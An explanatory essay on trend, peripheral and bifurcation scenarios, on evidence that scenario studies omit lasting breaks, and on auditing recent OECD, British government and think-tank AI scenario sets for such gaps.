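# Scenario methods for forecasting beyond trend extrapolation

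## What trend, peripheral and bifurcation scenarios are

A scenario describes one possible future and how it comes about. Governments, companies and research bodies write scenarios when a choice made now will have effects decades later, in a world nobody can confidently predict. Many are trend scenarios, which carry present trends forward, a little faster or a little slower. Peripheral and bifurcation scenarios break with the trend. A peripheral scenario includes unlikely or extreme events, such as a war or an epidemic, and so follows a discontinuous path. A bifurcation scenario centres on a point at which a small difference in conditions sends a system onto one of two or more qualitatively different paths. These terms come from foresight, the organised study of possible futures, and from environmental and business research. The same distinctions apply to the scenarios people now write to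 forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a claim about what could happen if certain conditions hold, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached, and anyone can check its accuracy once the date has passed. The strategist Herman Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from the theatre while working at RAND, an American defence research institute. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that draw attention to causes and decision points. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' panel on climate science, describes them as "neither predictions nor forecasts". *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts studies by whether users want to know what will happen, what can happen or how to reach a target. It counts some predictive work as scenarios because many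 practitioners do, but concedes that Kahn and Wiener would not have.

*Global Discontinuity* (2023), an article on scenario studies of the whole world, gives three reasons for not simply predicting the future. People know too little about the present state of a complex system. The system can also reorganise itself in ways that people cannot infer from its past. And its course depends on choices that people have not yet made, in response to conditions that do not yet exist. More data would help with the first problem, but much less with the other two.

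Scenarios come in sets because of the same uncertainty. Readers tend to treat a single scenario as a forecast, but when they see several together, they have to ask what would lead to one rather than another. *Cloudy crystal balls* (Greeuw, van Asselt and colleagues, 2000), a review for the European Environment Agency, reports that the IPCC wrote four storylines for its emissions scenarios of around 2000 and decided to have no "best guess" among them.

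In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) examined how the field defines the word. They searched a library of scenario literature for phrases such as "a scenario is", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were real definitions and counted the words in them. They then used the most common words to write a composite definition, which describes a scenario as a possible and plausible narrative about the future and forces outside the user's control, belonging to a systematically prepared set whose members differ in some meaningful way.

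A scenario is plausible, as the term is used here, if its story is coherent and each step could cause the next. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, every step is believable, but the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true. Plausible scenarios are therefore often improbable, and this is not a flaw.

None of the 26 commonest words on Spaniol and Rowland's list refers to a break or a surprise. "Consistent" is there, and so is "present". A scenario that extends today's trends for fifty years meets the composite definition in full, and so does a set made up of nothing else, provided its members differ enough. (Most of the 77 definitions come from one school, in which groups build narratives by discussion, so other traditions might yield a different list.)

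### Trend and peripheral scenarios

In 1980 Ducot and Lubben distinguished trend scenarios, which extrapolate from existing trends, from peripheral scenarios, which include unlikely and extreme events. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) adopted this distinction in *An updated scenario typology* and emphasized the shape of the path to the future, which is linear in trend scenarios and discontinuous in peripheral ones.

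The change of emphasis matters because likely events can also break a path. Greeuw and colleagues divide surprises into four kinds: those that are unimaginable at the time; those that are imaginable but improbable, like a global nuclear war; those that are imaginable and probable, like an oil price shock; and "certain surprises", like earthquakes and recessions. A smooth fifty-year growth curve leaves out recessions, even though everyone knows another will come.

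A trend scenario can also fail because it ignores reactions to the trend itself. The scenario planner Peter Schwartz, whom van Notten and colleagues cite, warned against the "unbroken line", a condition that changes without provoking any response. If traffic keeps doubling, it will at some point lead to tolls, new railways or angry voters, all of which an extrapolation of traffic counts leaves out.

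Researchers disagree about how much this counts against trend scenarios. Greeuw and colleagues, following Schwartz, deny that they are real scenarios and call them "trend stories". Van Notten and colleagues class extrapolations among the simple scenarios, but they add that "simple" does not mean poor and that business-as-usual scenarios suit an organisation that wants to fine-tune its present strategy. This milder view seems right for a short-term or narrow question, though it does not justify a long-term set made up only of trend scenarios.

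Van Notten and colleagues built their typology from about 70 scenario studies and tested it on 18 of them. It has three themes (why a study exists, how its authors worked, and what the scenarios contain) and 14 characteristics. Each characteristic has extremes, but hybrids are common. Van Notten published a later classification in 2006, based on some 100 studies, according to Learning for Sustainability, a site that collects foresight resources.

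| Theme | Characteristic | Extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Project goal: exploration or decision support | Norms | descriptive / normative |
| | Vantage point | forward from the present / back from a chosen future |
| | Subject | an issue, an area or an institution |
| | Time scale | long (25 years or more) / short (3 to 10 years) |
| | Spatial scale | global or supranational / national or local |
| Process design: intuitive or formal | Data | qualitative / quantitative |
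| | Data collection | participatory / desk research |
| | Resources | extensive / limited |
| | Institutional conditions | open / constrained |
| Scenario content: complex or simple | Temporal nature | a path / a snapshot of the end state |
| | Variables | heterogeneous / homogeneous |
| | Dynamics | peripheral / trend |
| | Level of deviation | alternative / conventional |
| | Level of integration | high / low |

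Two rows near the bottom, dynamics and level of deviation, are easy to confuse. "Peripheral" describes the path inside a single scenario, while "alternative" describes how far apart the scenarios in a set are. Suppose an energy agency writes three scenarios in which demand grows by 1, 2 and 3 percent a year. After fifty years, demand stands at about 1.6, 2.7 and 4.4 times its starting level. The outcomes differ enough, in air quality and the number of power stations, that the set could fairly be called alternative. But none of the three scenarios is peripheral, because each curve is smooth from beginning to end.

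The IPCC's four storylines are a real example. They contrast economic with environmental values and a globalising world with a regional one, yet van Notten and colleagues use them to illustrate the trend type. A wide spread of end states is therefore no evidence that a set contains a break. The two characteristics are not wholly independent, however. The typology's definition of a conventional scenario excludes disruptive events, so it has no proper place for a set whose scenarios all pass through the same crash and end up much alike. Van Notten and colleagues acknowledge that some of their characteristics overlap.

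### The VISIONS project

Van Notten and colleagues use VISIONS as their example of peripheral scenarios. This project on the future of Europe ran from March 1998 to March 2001 under the auspices of the European Commission. The nine research institutes involved wrote scenarios reaching 50 years ahead for Europe as a whole, and others for Venice, the north-west of England and the Green Heart, the countryside between Amsterdam, Utrecht and The Hague.

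The European scenarios began at a two-day workshop, where people from business, government, science and campaigning groups heard expert lectures and then invented storylines. The project team grouped the storylines into three clusters and filled the gaps from background research. Greeuw and colleagues summarise the three resulting drafts. In *Knowledge is King*, information technology transforms the economy and divides society into those with access to knowledge and those without. In *Big is Beautiful*, very large companies gain much of the state's power through mergers and privatisation, in a European Union of 27 members. In *Convulsive Change*, storms, drought and migration bring the economy close to collapse.

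Van Notten and colleagues class such scenarios as peripheral because they include severe disruptions and action-reaction mechanisms, in which a development provokes a response that alters its course. *Convulsive Change* illustrates such a mechanism. Climate damage forces Europe to spend heavily on cutting emissions and on adaptation, and this spending creates an environmental industry that helps the economy recover.

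The project called its breaks in trend "bifurcations", and they included extreme climatic change and the failure of European integration. The second contradicts two of the draft scenarios, since the Union grows in *Big is Beautiful* and government moves fully to the European level at the end of *Convulsive Change*. The team presented the bifurcations alongside the scenarios as teasers to stimulate the imagination.

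Critics found the choice of bifurcations somewhat arbitrary, and the drafting procedure partly supports them. As Greeuw and colleagues describe it, the team had steps for grouping storylines and filling gaps but none for deciding which breaks to include. It also dropped some "wild" or highly controversial assumptions, or made them more plausible, which worked against including breaks. Placing breaks beside the stories is another weakness. A break may set readers thinking, but it does not change the story's path unless someone works out its consequences. The favourable verdict on VISIONS also comes from people close to the project, because van Notten and colleagues worked at the International Centre for Integrative Studies in Maastricht, which took part in it.

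VISIONS used "bifurcation" for almost any break in a trend. The stricter sense, which comes from the mathematics of changing systems, requires a branching point where a small difference decides the outcome. For example, a bank with nervous depositors can carry on for years, but if slightly more of them withdraw their money, the rest rush to do the same and the bank fails. No extreme event is needed. Extreme climatic change is an outcome, so a scenario about it describes a bifurcation in the strict sense only if it identifies the condition that decides whether Europe reaches that outcome. *Scenario types and techniques* describes a related view of society, which it attributes to Mannermaa, in which phases of good predictability alternate with chaotic bifurcations. Forecasting suits the predictable phases, and assessing the future at the bifurcations is harder.

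In van Notten and colleagues' scheme, a bifurcation scenario would count as peripheral because its path is discontinuous. The two are still worth distinguishing because the writer develops them differently. A peripheral scenario starts from an event the writer picks and traces its consequences, while a bifurcation scenario requires the writer to find the condition on which the path depends and describe what happens if it is met and if it is not.

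### Lasting breaks and passing shocks

*Global Discontinuity* uses the word "discontinuity" only for a significant shift in the structure and dynamics of a system, and distinguishes it from a transient perturbation, after which the system returns to its previous trajectory. If a strike halts a factory for a month and output then returns to its old trend, the strike was a transient perturbation. If customers have meanwhile found another supplier and output settles permanently on a lower trend, the strike began a discontinuity. The two cases look the same in the first weeks, and a forecaster may have to wait years to find out which has occurred, though a scenario writer can stipulate it.

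van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, his doctoral thesis, lists changes in Europe that few people would have predicted a quarter of a century earlier, among them the collapse of communism, the reunification of Germany and the single currency. He also cautions against taking a run of recent upheavals as a sign that discontinuities have become more frequent, since disruption is common throughout history.

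A hidden discontinuity arises without a dramatic moment, from slow change or from several unremarkable trends acting together. For example, if a population ages a little each year while birth rates slowly fall and medicine improves, a pension system can become unable to pay promised benefits, even if no single year's figures look alarming.

Three popular terms are closely related to these scenarios. A wild card is a low-probability, high-impact event that, according to van 't Klooster and Haasnoot (2020), may be the prelude to a sudden break with the status quo. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change causes a large one that is often hard to reverse. A black swan, in the sense the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized, is a high-impact event that people did not expect but later explain as though it had been foreseeable.

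### Terms from AI forecasting

Most of the AI systems that forecasters write about are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly shows the network examples, called training data, and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. A language model's training data is mostly text, which the model learns to predict piece by piece. Developers often train the model further by having it attempt tasks and using a score to reward success.

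Compute means the computing resources that training or running a model uses up. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, a standard approximation puts the training compute *C* at six times the number of parameters *N* multiplied by the number of pieces of text *D*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

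A bigger model and more data thus both cost compute, and doubling the two together quadruples the bill.

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's error and the compute, data and parameters that went into training it. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure the error of each and fit a curve through the results. When developers keep model size and data in good balance, the curve often has a simple form:

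error = *E* + *k* / *C*^*a*

*E* is the error that remains however much compute is used, and *k* and *a* are constants from the fit. The exponent *a* is small, so returns diminish steadily. If *a* were 0.1, to take an illustrative value, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the error above *E*, and removing a fifth of the rest would take ten times as much again. The law summarizes past measurements, so using it beyond their range is extrapolation, the same step that produces a trend scenario.

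The error in a scaling law usually measures how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to the work it can do. To forecast that, forecasters often use the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it may need only minutes for those it completes.

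A forecast that extends a past rise in time horizons commonly depends on three trends continuing: developers keep adding compute and data, these additions keep lowering the error, and lower error keeps lengthening the tasks models can complete. Better training methods can also lengthen horizons without extra compute, so a break in one of these trends might slow the rise or barely affect it.

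## The evidence that scenario studies leave out breaks

Planners often recommend scenarios because a set of them can include surprises that a single forecast misses. Two reviews, from 1999 and 2005, checked whether published scenarios include such surprises. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a survey of 52 works that evaluate scenario practice, summarises both reviews.

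### Reviews of published studies

In *The Future Shocks* (2005), van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt compared 22 scenario studies, eleven of which included discontinuities. They used van Notten's earlier typology to see what those eleven had in common. Ten came from an intuitive process, in which people develop stories in group sessions, mostly from qualitative knowledge. The other came from a formal process, which follows a fixed procedure and relies more on expert judgement and figures. None of the model-based studies in the sample included a discontinuity.

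The other patterns were weaker. Seven of the eleven studies aimed to raise awareness, and the other four aimed to help readers find where they could influence the future. Seven told complex stories of action and reaction, and four told simple ones, so a writer can include a break without an elaborate plot.

The strength of the finding about models depends on how many of the 22 studies used them. If using a model made no difference to whether a study included a break, three model-based studies would all fall among the eleven without breaks about one time in nine, so three would be weak evidence. Five would all do so only about one time in 57. Even a strong correlation would not show that using a model causes a study to leave out breaks, because an organisation that wants a smooth baseline may choose a model for that reason.

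The earlier review came from the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In the study addendum to *New World Coming* (1999), the commission examined 20 scenario studies of American security. According to the European Environment Agency, it found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns and that they rarely considered developments that could combine into startling new behaviour. Because the commission judged the studies' emphasis and did not count breaks, its 20 studies can't simply be added to the 22.

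Eleven of the 20 security studies used the method associated with the oil company Shell, or a variant of it. In this method, a group picks the two most important and uncertain driving forces and builds scenarios around them. Historians of the field class it as intuitive, so the two reviews together suggest that intuitive methods allow for breaks but do not reliably produce them. One likely reason is that a group asked for the most important uncertainties will name the ones it already worries about.

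The commission itself did better on at least one point, warning in its main report that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New World Coming* reported this warning in December 1999, less than two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The IPCC's exclusion of surprises

The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), usually called SRES, explicitly left out breaks. Researchers used six computer models to turn four storylines into 40 scenarios. They intended the set to represent the range of driving forces and emissions in the existing literature, and excluded "only outlying 'surprise' or 'disaster' scenarios".

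This is better evidence of an omission than either review, since it does not depend on a reviewer's reading of the scenarios. It does not prove that the omission was a mistake, because the scenario set was meant to supply emissions figures for studies of climate change and its effects, and a summary of the literature can reasonably leave out the extremes.

But the rule also reinforces any bias already in the literature. If few researchers write about breaks, their scenarios are excluded as outliers, and researchers who later consult the standard set will find no breaks in it. Because the IPCC gave no probabilities, readers cannot tell from the set how likely the excluded futures are.

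The terms of reference also ruled out any scenario that assumed new climate policies, such as meeting the Kyoto Protocol's targets. This gave governments a baseline for judging such policies, but it meant that none of the 40 scenarios could show governments responding to warming with an explicit climate policy.

### The continuity-bias argument

In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart (2020) describe a "continuity bias" in the global assessments that support international policy on climate, biodiversity and energy, which tend to consider only futures that unfold gradually from present patterns. They argue that climate change, inequality and other stresses are pushing the world towards thresholds beyond which its institutions or ecosystems could reorganise or collapse. Assessments that leave out such outcomes lead governments to consider only gradual reforms, so emergency preparation and deeper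 institutional change get too little attention.

For contrast, they return to a set that the Global Scenario Group, an international team of scientists, began developing in 1995:

- *Conventional Worlds* keep today's values and institutions, under either free markets or active reform.
- *Barbarization* leads to an authoritarian "fortress world" or to outright collapse.
- *Great Transitions* lead to new forms of society, either in small self-sufficient communities or in a renewed global civilisation.

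Raskin and Swart place nearly all mainstream policy assessments in the first group.

Both men belonged to the Global Scenario Group, so they are recommending their own work. Swart also co-edited the IPCC's 2000 report, so he is criticising a process he took part in. Rothman and Kok, who wrote *Global Discontinuity* with Raskin and four others in 2023, are doing the same. They had helped to write the narratives for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the scenarios that climate researchers developed in the 2010s to succeed the IPCC's set. Colleagues had asked for "radical change in political landscapes" in these pathways, but the numerical versions stayed smooth.

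Rothman and colleagues trace the bias to four causes, one of which is the assumption that historical change is gradual. They cite Harvey Brooks, who wrote in 1986 of an "evolutionary paradigm" in which the world changes in small steps that a surprise-free model can describe. Researchers who hold this view don't see that a set of smooth curves leaves anything out.

Scientific reticence is another reason scenario studies leave out breaks. Scientists learn to demand strong evidence for unusual claims, and a story about collapse looks like one. Rothman and colleagues reply that scenarios do not need such evidence, because nobody claims they will happen. This is a good point, but they go too far when they call essential continuity arguably the least plausible future of all. Any detailed path is improbable, including one with a particular collapse in it. They need only the weaker claim that some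 lasting break is likely.

The third cause is political. Governments take part in many assessments, and officials from dozens of countries have to agree on the result. Rothman and colleagues report that the need for consensus ruled out even imaginative titles for the IPCC's scenarios. They contrast this with the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a review of the world's ecosystems in the early 2000s, whose non-governmental leadership allowed more freedom. Yet they also list that assessment among those that kept to smooth paths, so non-governmental leadership was evidently not enough to get breaks included.

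Mathematical convenience may explain the rest. Global assessments rely on integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy use and the climate in one system of equations. Modellers calibrate them by adjusting the numbers in the equations until the results match past data, then run the same equations decades ahead. If income and energy use rose together in the past, they will keep doing so in the model unless a modeller intervenes. Modellers often write the accompanying stories too, so the stories tend to contain what the models can represent.

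Rothman and colleagues based the four causes on their "collective experience" and did not test them on a sample of studies. The model-based studies in *The Future Shocks* contain no breaks, which fits the last cause best. The IPCC's scenarios cannot show which causes mattered, because the project combined cautious scientists, government oversight and six models.

### Replies to the argument

Brooks also described a defence of smooth scenarios, the hope that surprises will "average out" over a long period. Whether they do depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Suppose that each year an independent shock permanently raises or lowers a country's output, typically by 3 percent. After 25 years, the combined effect is typically 3 × √25, or 15 percent of output, but this changes the average annual growth rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. A longer period therefore makes the average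 growth rate easier to predict and the level of output harder to predict.

The defence is even weaker if a break changes the growth rate itself. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for fifty years ends at about 2.7 times its starting size. If growth drops to 1 percent after the first ten years, it ends at 1.8 times, and it does not recover later unless something else changes. Averaging works well for passing shocks, such as many recessions, but a forecaster cannot assume that discontinuities will average out.

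Modellers can answer that they have to calibrate their models to the past because it is the only source of data. Without calibration, a model can produce almost any result its owner likes. This justifies using calibrated models for trend scenarios, but not limiting a set of scenarios to what those models produce. A scenario writer can assume a break at a given date, change the relevant equations from then on, and label the new numbers as assumptions. Rothman and colleagues suggest treating such a future as two fairly stable periods, before and after a reorganisation, and accept that the second may need different mathematics.

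Models do not always produce smooth futures either. In *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that Rothman and colleagues count among the early scenarios of major social change, population and industrial output rise and then collapse in several computer runs. Its model contained feedbacks and limits that could reverse a trend. More recently, researchers have added wild cards to existing scenario sets. For example, Pedde and colleagues combined the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways with events such as a global pandemic and the collapse of the internet.

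Business and military scenarios may also be better at including breaks than environmental ones. Rothman and colleagues concede this possibility, which two anonymous reviewers had raised, and admit that they paid little attention to either field. In support, they cite two books about surprises and a study of abrupt climate change, which show that such writing exists but not that it is typical.

The military evidence is mixed. In *All Possible Wars?*, Tangredi (2000) compared 36 studies of future security to prepare for an American defence review. He found that most studies agreed on sixteen points and had no clear majority view on nine others. He then checked the results against more than 300 other sources. These works contained enough wild cards to fill a chapter, so military writers had thought about breaks.

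Tangredi's main product, however, was a single scenario for 2001 to 2025 based on the majority view, with the wild cards listed separately as possibilities to hedge against. Such a scenario leaves out any break that only a few studies foresee. He wanted a shared baseline because a defence review involves many organisations with conflicting agendas, which would otherwise end up planning for different futures.

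Other military and intelligence reviewers have also criticised their own field for assuming continuity. The foreword to a 2008 paper on strategic shocks by the American defence analyst Nathan Freier warns policymakers against "excessive adherence" to past convention. The US National Intelligence Council (NIC), which publishes the long-range outlooks *Global Trends*, commissioned an academic review of the first four editions to look for blind spots. According to the NIC's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the earlier editions had assumed that the United States would remain central to the international system. Readers can easily miss such an assumption because it does not appear as a trend on any chart. These complaints and the Hart-Rudman findings make it doubtful that security scenarios as a class avoid the bias towards continuity.

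The European Environment Agency found that people often cite a few classic corporate success stories as proof of what scenarios can do. These cases cannot show how often companies consider breaks.

A set of scenarios can also be too extreme to use. In 2002, Hodgkinson and Wright described their failed attempt to help a company's senior managers rethink its future through scenarios. The threats were so serious and the options so bleak that the managers avoided engaging with the message. The European Environment Agency concludes from this case that managers may reject scenarios that offer no workable response. This is only one company, and the problem was the lack of a good option, which can result from a slow decline as easily as from a sudden break. A writer who includes a collapse should therefore also work out what the reader could do before or after it.

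Scenarios can also fail because they are very broad. Raskin and Swart say the world now contains elements of all the Global Scenario Group's futures. That may be true, but the set is hard to use as a guide, since almost any news will fit one of its three groups.

### How far small samples support the claim

The reviewers chose the 22 studies in *The Future Shocks* rather than sampling them at random, and a different choice could have raised or lowered the share with discontinuities. Even if the studies had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30 and 70 percent. The result also depends on the definition of a discontinuity. A reviewer who counts every recession will find more breaks than one who counts only lasting changes in how an economy works.

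The security sample is limited differently, in that all 20 studies concerned the United States and date from 1999 or earlier. Tangredi's review is easier to check than most because he stated his selection criteria and tested his findings on a much larger body of work, but he aimed to find agreement, not to count breaks. The European Environment Agency found its 52 works through expert suggestions and by following citations, and it warns that it must have missed important ones.

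Some of these publications also share an author, so there are fewer independent sources than titles. Van Notten concluded in his thesis that scenario studies do not routinely consider discontinuity, and called for a "culture of curiosity" in the organisations that commission them. He was also lead author on the 22-study comparison. Raskin co-wrote both statements of the continuity-bias argument.

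It is also not obvious how many studies should include a break. Half would be plenty if most covered the next five years, but it seems low for studies that look ahead 25 years or more, given how much Europe changed in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

Large global assessments that get their numbers from models have seldom included lasting breaks, and the IPCC excluded some of them by rule. How often other scenario studies leave out lasting breaks is unknown, so the evidence doesn't support the same claim about scenario studies in general. Anyone relying on a particular set of scenarios will learn more by examining it directly.

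### An audit for any set

Four questions are enough for a first check. A reader can answer them using only the scenarios and, if a model produced the numbers, the model's equations or main assumptions.

| Question | How to check | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does any variable change direction? | Plot each main variable over the whole period and look for a rise that becomes a fall, or the reverse. | If none does, the set may be pure extrapolation. If one does, it may still be a smooth peak. |
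| Does any causal relation change? | Write down what drives what at the start and at the end. In a model, compare the equations for the first and last years. | A lasting change is the best sign of a discontinuity. |
| Does any scenario begin with an event? | Find the first development in each story that is more than a continuing trend. | An event suggests a peripheral scenario, unless everything later returns to its old path. |
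| Would a single growth rate, set higher or lower for each scenario, reproduce the whole set? | Redraw each main variable at its average growth rate and compare the two curves year by year. | If the curves match, these variables follow trends, however far apart they end. |

A "yes" to the first question proves little by itself. In two of the IPCC's four storylines, world population peaks around mid-century and then declines, but gradually, as birth rates fall. The third question can also mislead, because a bifurcation or a hidden discontinuity can occur without a dramatic event. The question about causal relations deserves the most weight. If energy use rises with income at the start of a scenario but not at the end, the system has changed in a way that a faster or slower trend would not capture.

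The growth-rate test has to cover the whole curve because a break may not be visible from the end points alone. Suppose that demand for electricity grows by 4 percent a year for twenty years, falls by a quarter in the next year and then grows by 1.7 percent a year until year 50. It ends at about 2.7 times its starting level, almost the same as if it had grown by a steady 2 percent a year. But in year 20 it is 2.2 times the starting level, compared with 1.5 times under steady growth. A company that had built just enough power stations to meet that peak would have a quarter of its capacity idle a year later.

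## What recent AI scenario sets include and leave out

Since 2023, governments and research bodies have published several sets of AI scenarios, mostly to help officials test policies. Three recent sets are detailed enough to audit. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, has four scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has five. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five with two endings each. None of the three sets includes probabilities.

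### Speed of progress as the main difference

Hobbs and colleagues sort AI futures only by the speed of progress, which by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and rated AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects. Ratings run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. Scores stay at that level if progress stalls, and reach 5 on seven of the nine abilities if it accelerates.

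To make the speeds concrete, the team extrapolated the time horizon for software tasks, which started at 137 minutes and had been doubling about every seven months. Each scenario had its own rule for later doublings.

| Scenario | Rule for the time horizon | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | one more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | 2 days |
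| Progress continues | every doubling takes seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | each doubling comes 10 percent faster than the last | more than a month |

If progress slows, the doublings take 7, then 9.1, then 11.8 months, so only four or five fit in before mid-2030, compared with about eight at a steady pace. Under the last rule, each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before, so an unlimited number fit into 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), and the formula then gives an infinitely long task. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by reporting no figure beyond a month, because they think the measure breaks down there. They call the 10 percent reduction "relatively arbitrary", and nobody has measured it. With a 30 percent reduction, the most dramatic scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3 percent, in 2034.

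These days and months count every hour, day and night, so the team's month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. Someone working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that long. GO-Science puts the software horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. That is already three times the level at which the stall scenario had progress stopping. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level.

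Each OECD scenario has two variants. These eight variants change only what AI can do, not who controls it or how governments respond to it. In *Forgetful AI*, for instance, progress continues but memory lags behind, which lowers three of the nine scores by a point. The most extreme variant is superintelligence, in which AI outperforms the most capable humans at most or all tasks.

The scenarios include events only as possible reasons for a given speed of progress. In the stall scenario, progress stops mainly because existing methods reach their limits and no new ones replace them. The scenario also lists a fall in investment, public caution and government policy as possible causes, and each of the other scenarios has a similar sentence. But these causes would lead to very different worlds. If a financial crash stopped progress, progress might resume once investors returned, but if the methods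 had reached their limits, more money for the same methods would not help. A government deciding whether to support AI companies or basic research would need to know which kind of stall it faced.

Hobbs and colleagues admit that their scenarios are not exhaustive. They mention a path with a clear break, in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus, but do not develop it.

The other two teams also use speed, along with other factors. GO-Science groups its scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. None of them describes a real stall, since even the lowest capability score is for AI substantially better than 2026's. The Centre for Future Generations asks whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones lead the field.

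### From many combinations to a few scenarios

GO-Science chose its original five scenarios in 2023 using morphological analysis, which forms all combinations of several factors and removes those judged inconsistent. The team picked five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It checked every pair of outcomes for consistency and kept 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

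GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately left out largely benign futures. The team worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. For the 2026 edition, it added a more favourable scenario, made job losses a sixth uncertainty and scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Two extremes for each of six uncertainties would give 64 combinations, but the methods chapter doesn't describe a second round of filtering.

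| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slow Burn* | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Open Frontier* | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *Augmented Growth* | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Transformation Economy* | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| *Take-Off* | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios' scores differ on much more than speed. *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* have the same level of AI capability, but in the first, allies agree on safety standards and most workers keep their jobs, while in the second, two American companies dominate and unemployment reaches recession levels.

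The only GO-Science scenario with top capability has the lowest security score, so the set contains no fast take-off in which people keep control of AI. The set also has no future in which AI is very capable but few people use it. GO-Science lists this second gap as a limitation, since high costs, laws or distrust could keep capable systems out of use.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, and kept nine. It turned each of these into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions have agreed on binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

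To choose the nine, the team looked for "causal independence", meaning that the parameters should influence one another as little as possible. It set aside consequences, such as job losses, as "downstream" and more remote causes as "upstream". The upstream factors include:

- a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan that severely disrupts the supply of AI chips
- a global economic crisis
- a backlash in which more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely
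- a discontinuous take-off, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month

This step excludes peripheral events. A large shock matters because it changes many things at once. The team itself says a Taiwan crisis could cause a global recession, slow the growth of compute and make an arms race between the United States and China more likely. Such wide effects are a reason to include an event in a scenario, but they also make it fail a test of independence.

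The 512 combinations can still record some results of a shock, such as AI research not being automated. But a war, a recession and a technical limit could all produce the same combination. The yes-or-no answers also leave out when something happened and how suddenly. A discontinuous take-off describes the shape of the path, so once the team dropped it, no combination of the other answers could represent it.

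Cutting the 25 parameters to nine made practical sense, because the full set would have produced more than 33 million combinations. Restoring only the chip disruption, the economic crisis and the take-off would have raised the number from 512 to 4,096. Many of the extra combinations would have been contradictory, because the added factors partly determine the others. The team could have avoided the extra combinations by keeping its nine parameters and then testing every finished scenario against each upstream event.

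It removed most of the 512 combinations by judging parameters in pairs and triplets. Ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. One rule excludes an arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not give AI such priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. But governments might start racing merely because they expect those gains. Another rule excludes powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, unless they lead to large-scale misuse. The team dropped the version without such misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

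A third rule may have accidentally removed a major break. It excludes any future without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Taken literally, the rule excludes a Chinese developer being a year ahead of everyone. The team probably did not intend this, because its explanation of the rule describes the second condition as an American lead of at least a year.

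The team grouped the combinations left after filtering into about ten storylines. Twenty experts, chosen to have no direct ties to industry, commented on the drafts.

### Breaks inside the stories

Some events that the Centre for Future Generations set aside still occur in its scenarios. In *Hot War*, one of the endings of *Arms Race*, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains and slows the growth of compute. In both endings of *Diplomacy*, a major AI incident does the same. *Arms Race* originally led only to acute conflict, but the experts' comments persuaded the team to add an ending in which rival powers settle into a long standoff.

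The events make the stories much less smooth than the selection method alone would suggest. But the invasion occurs in only one branch, where an arms race is already under way. The set does not show what the loss of Taiwanese chips would do if progress had levelled off or a few companies dominated the market. The British set has the same weakness, since a conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of compute only in *Open Frontier*.

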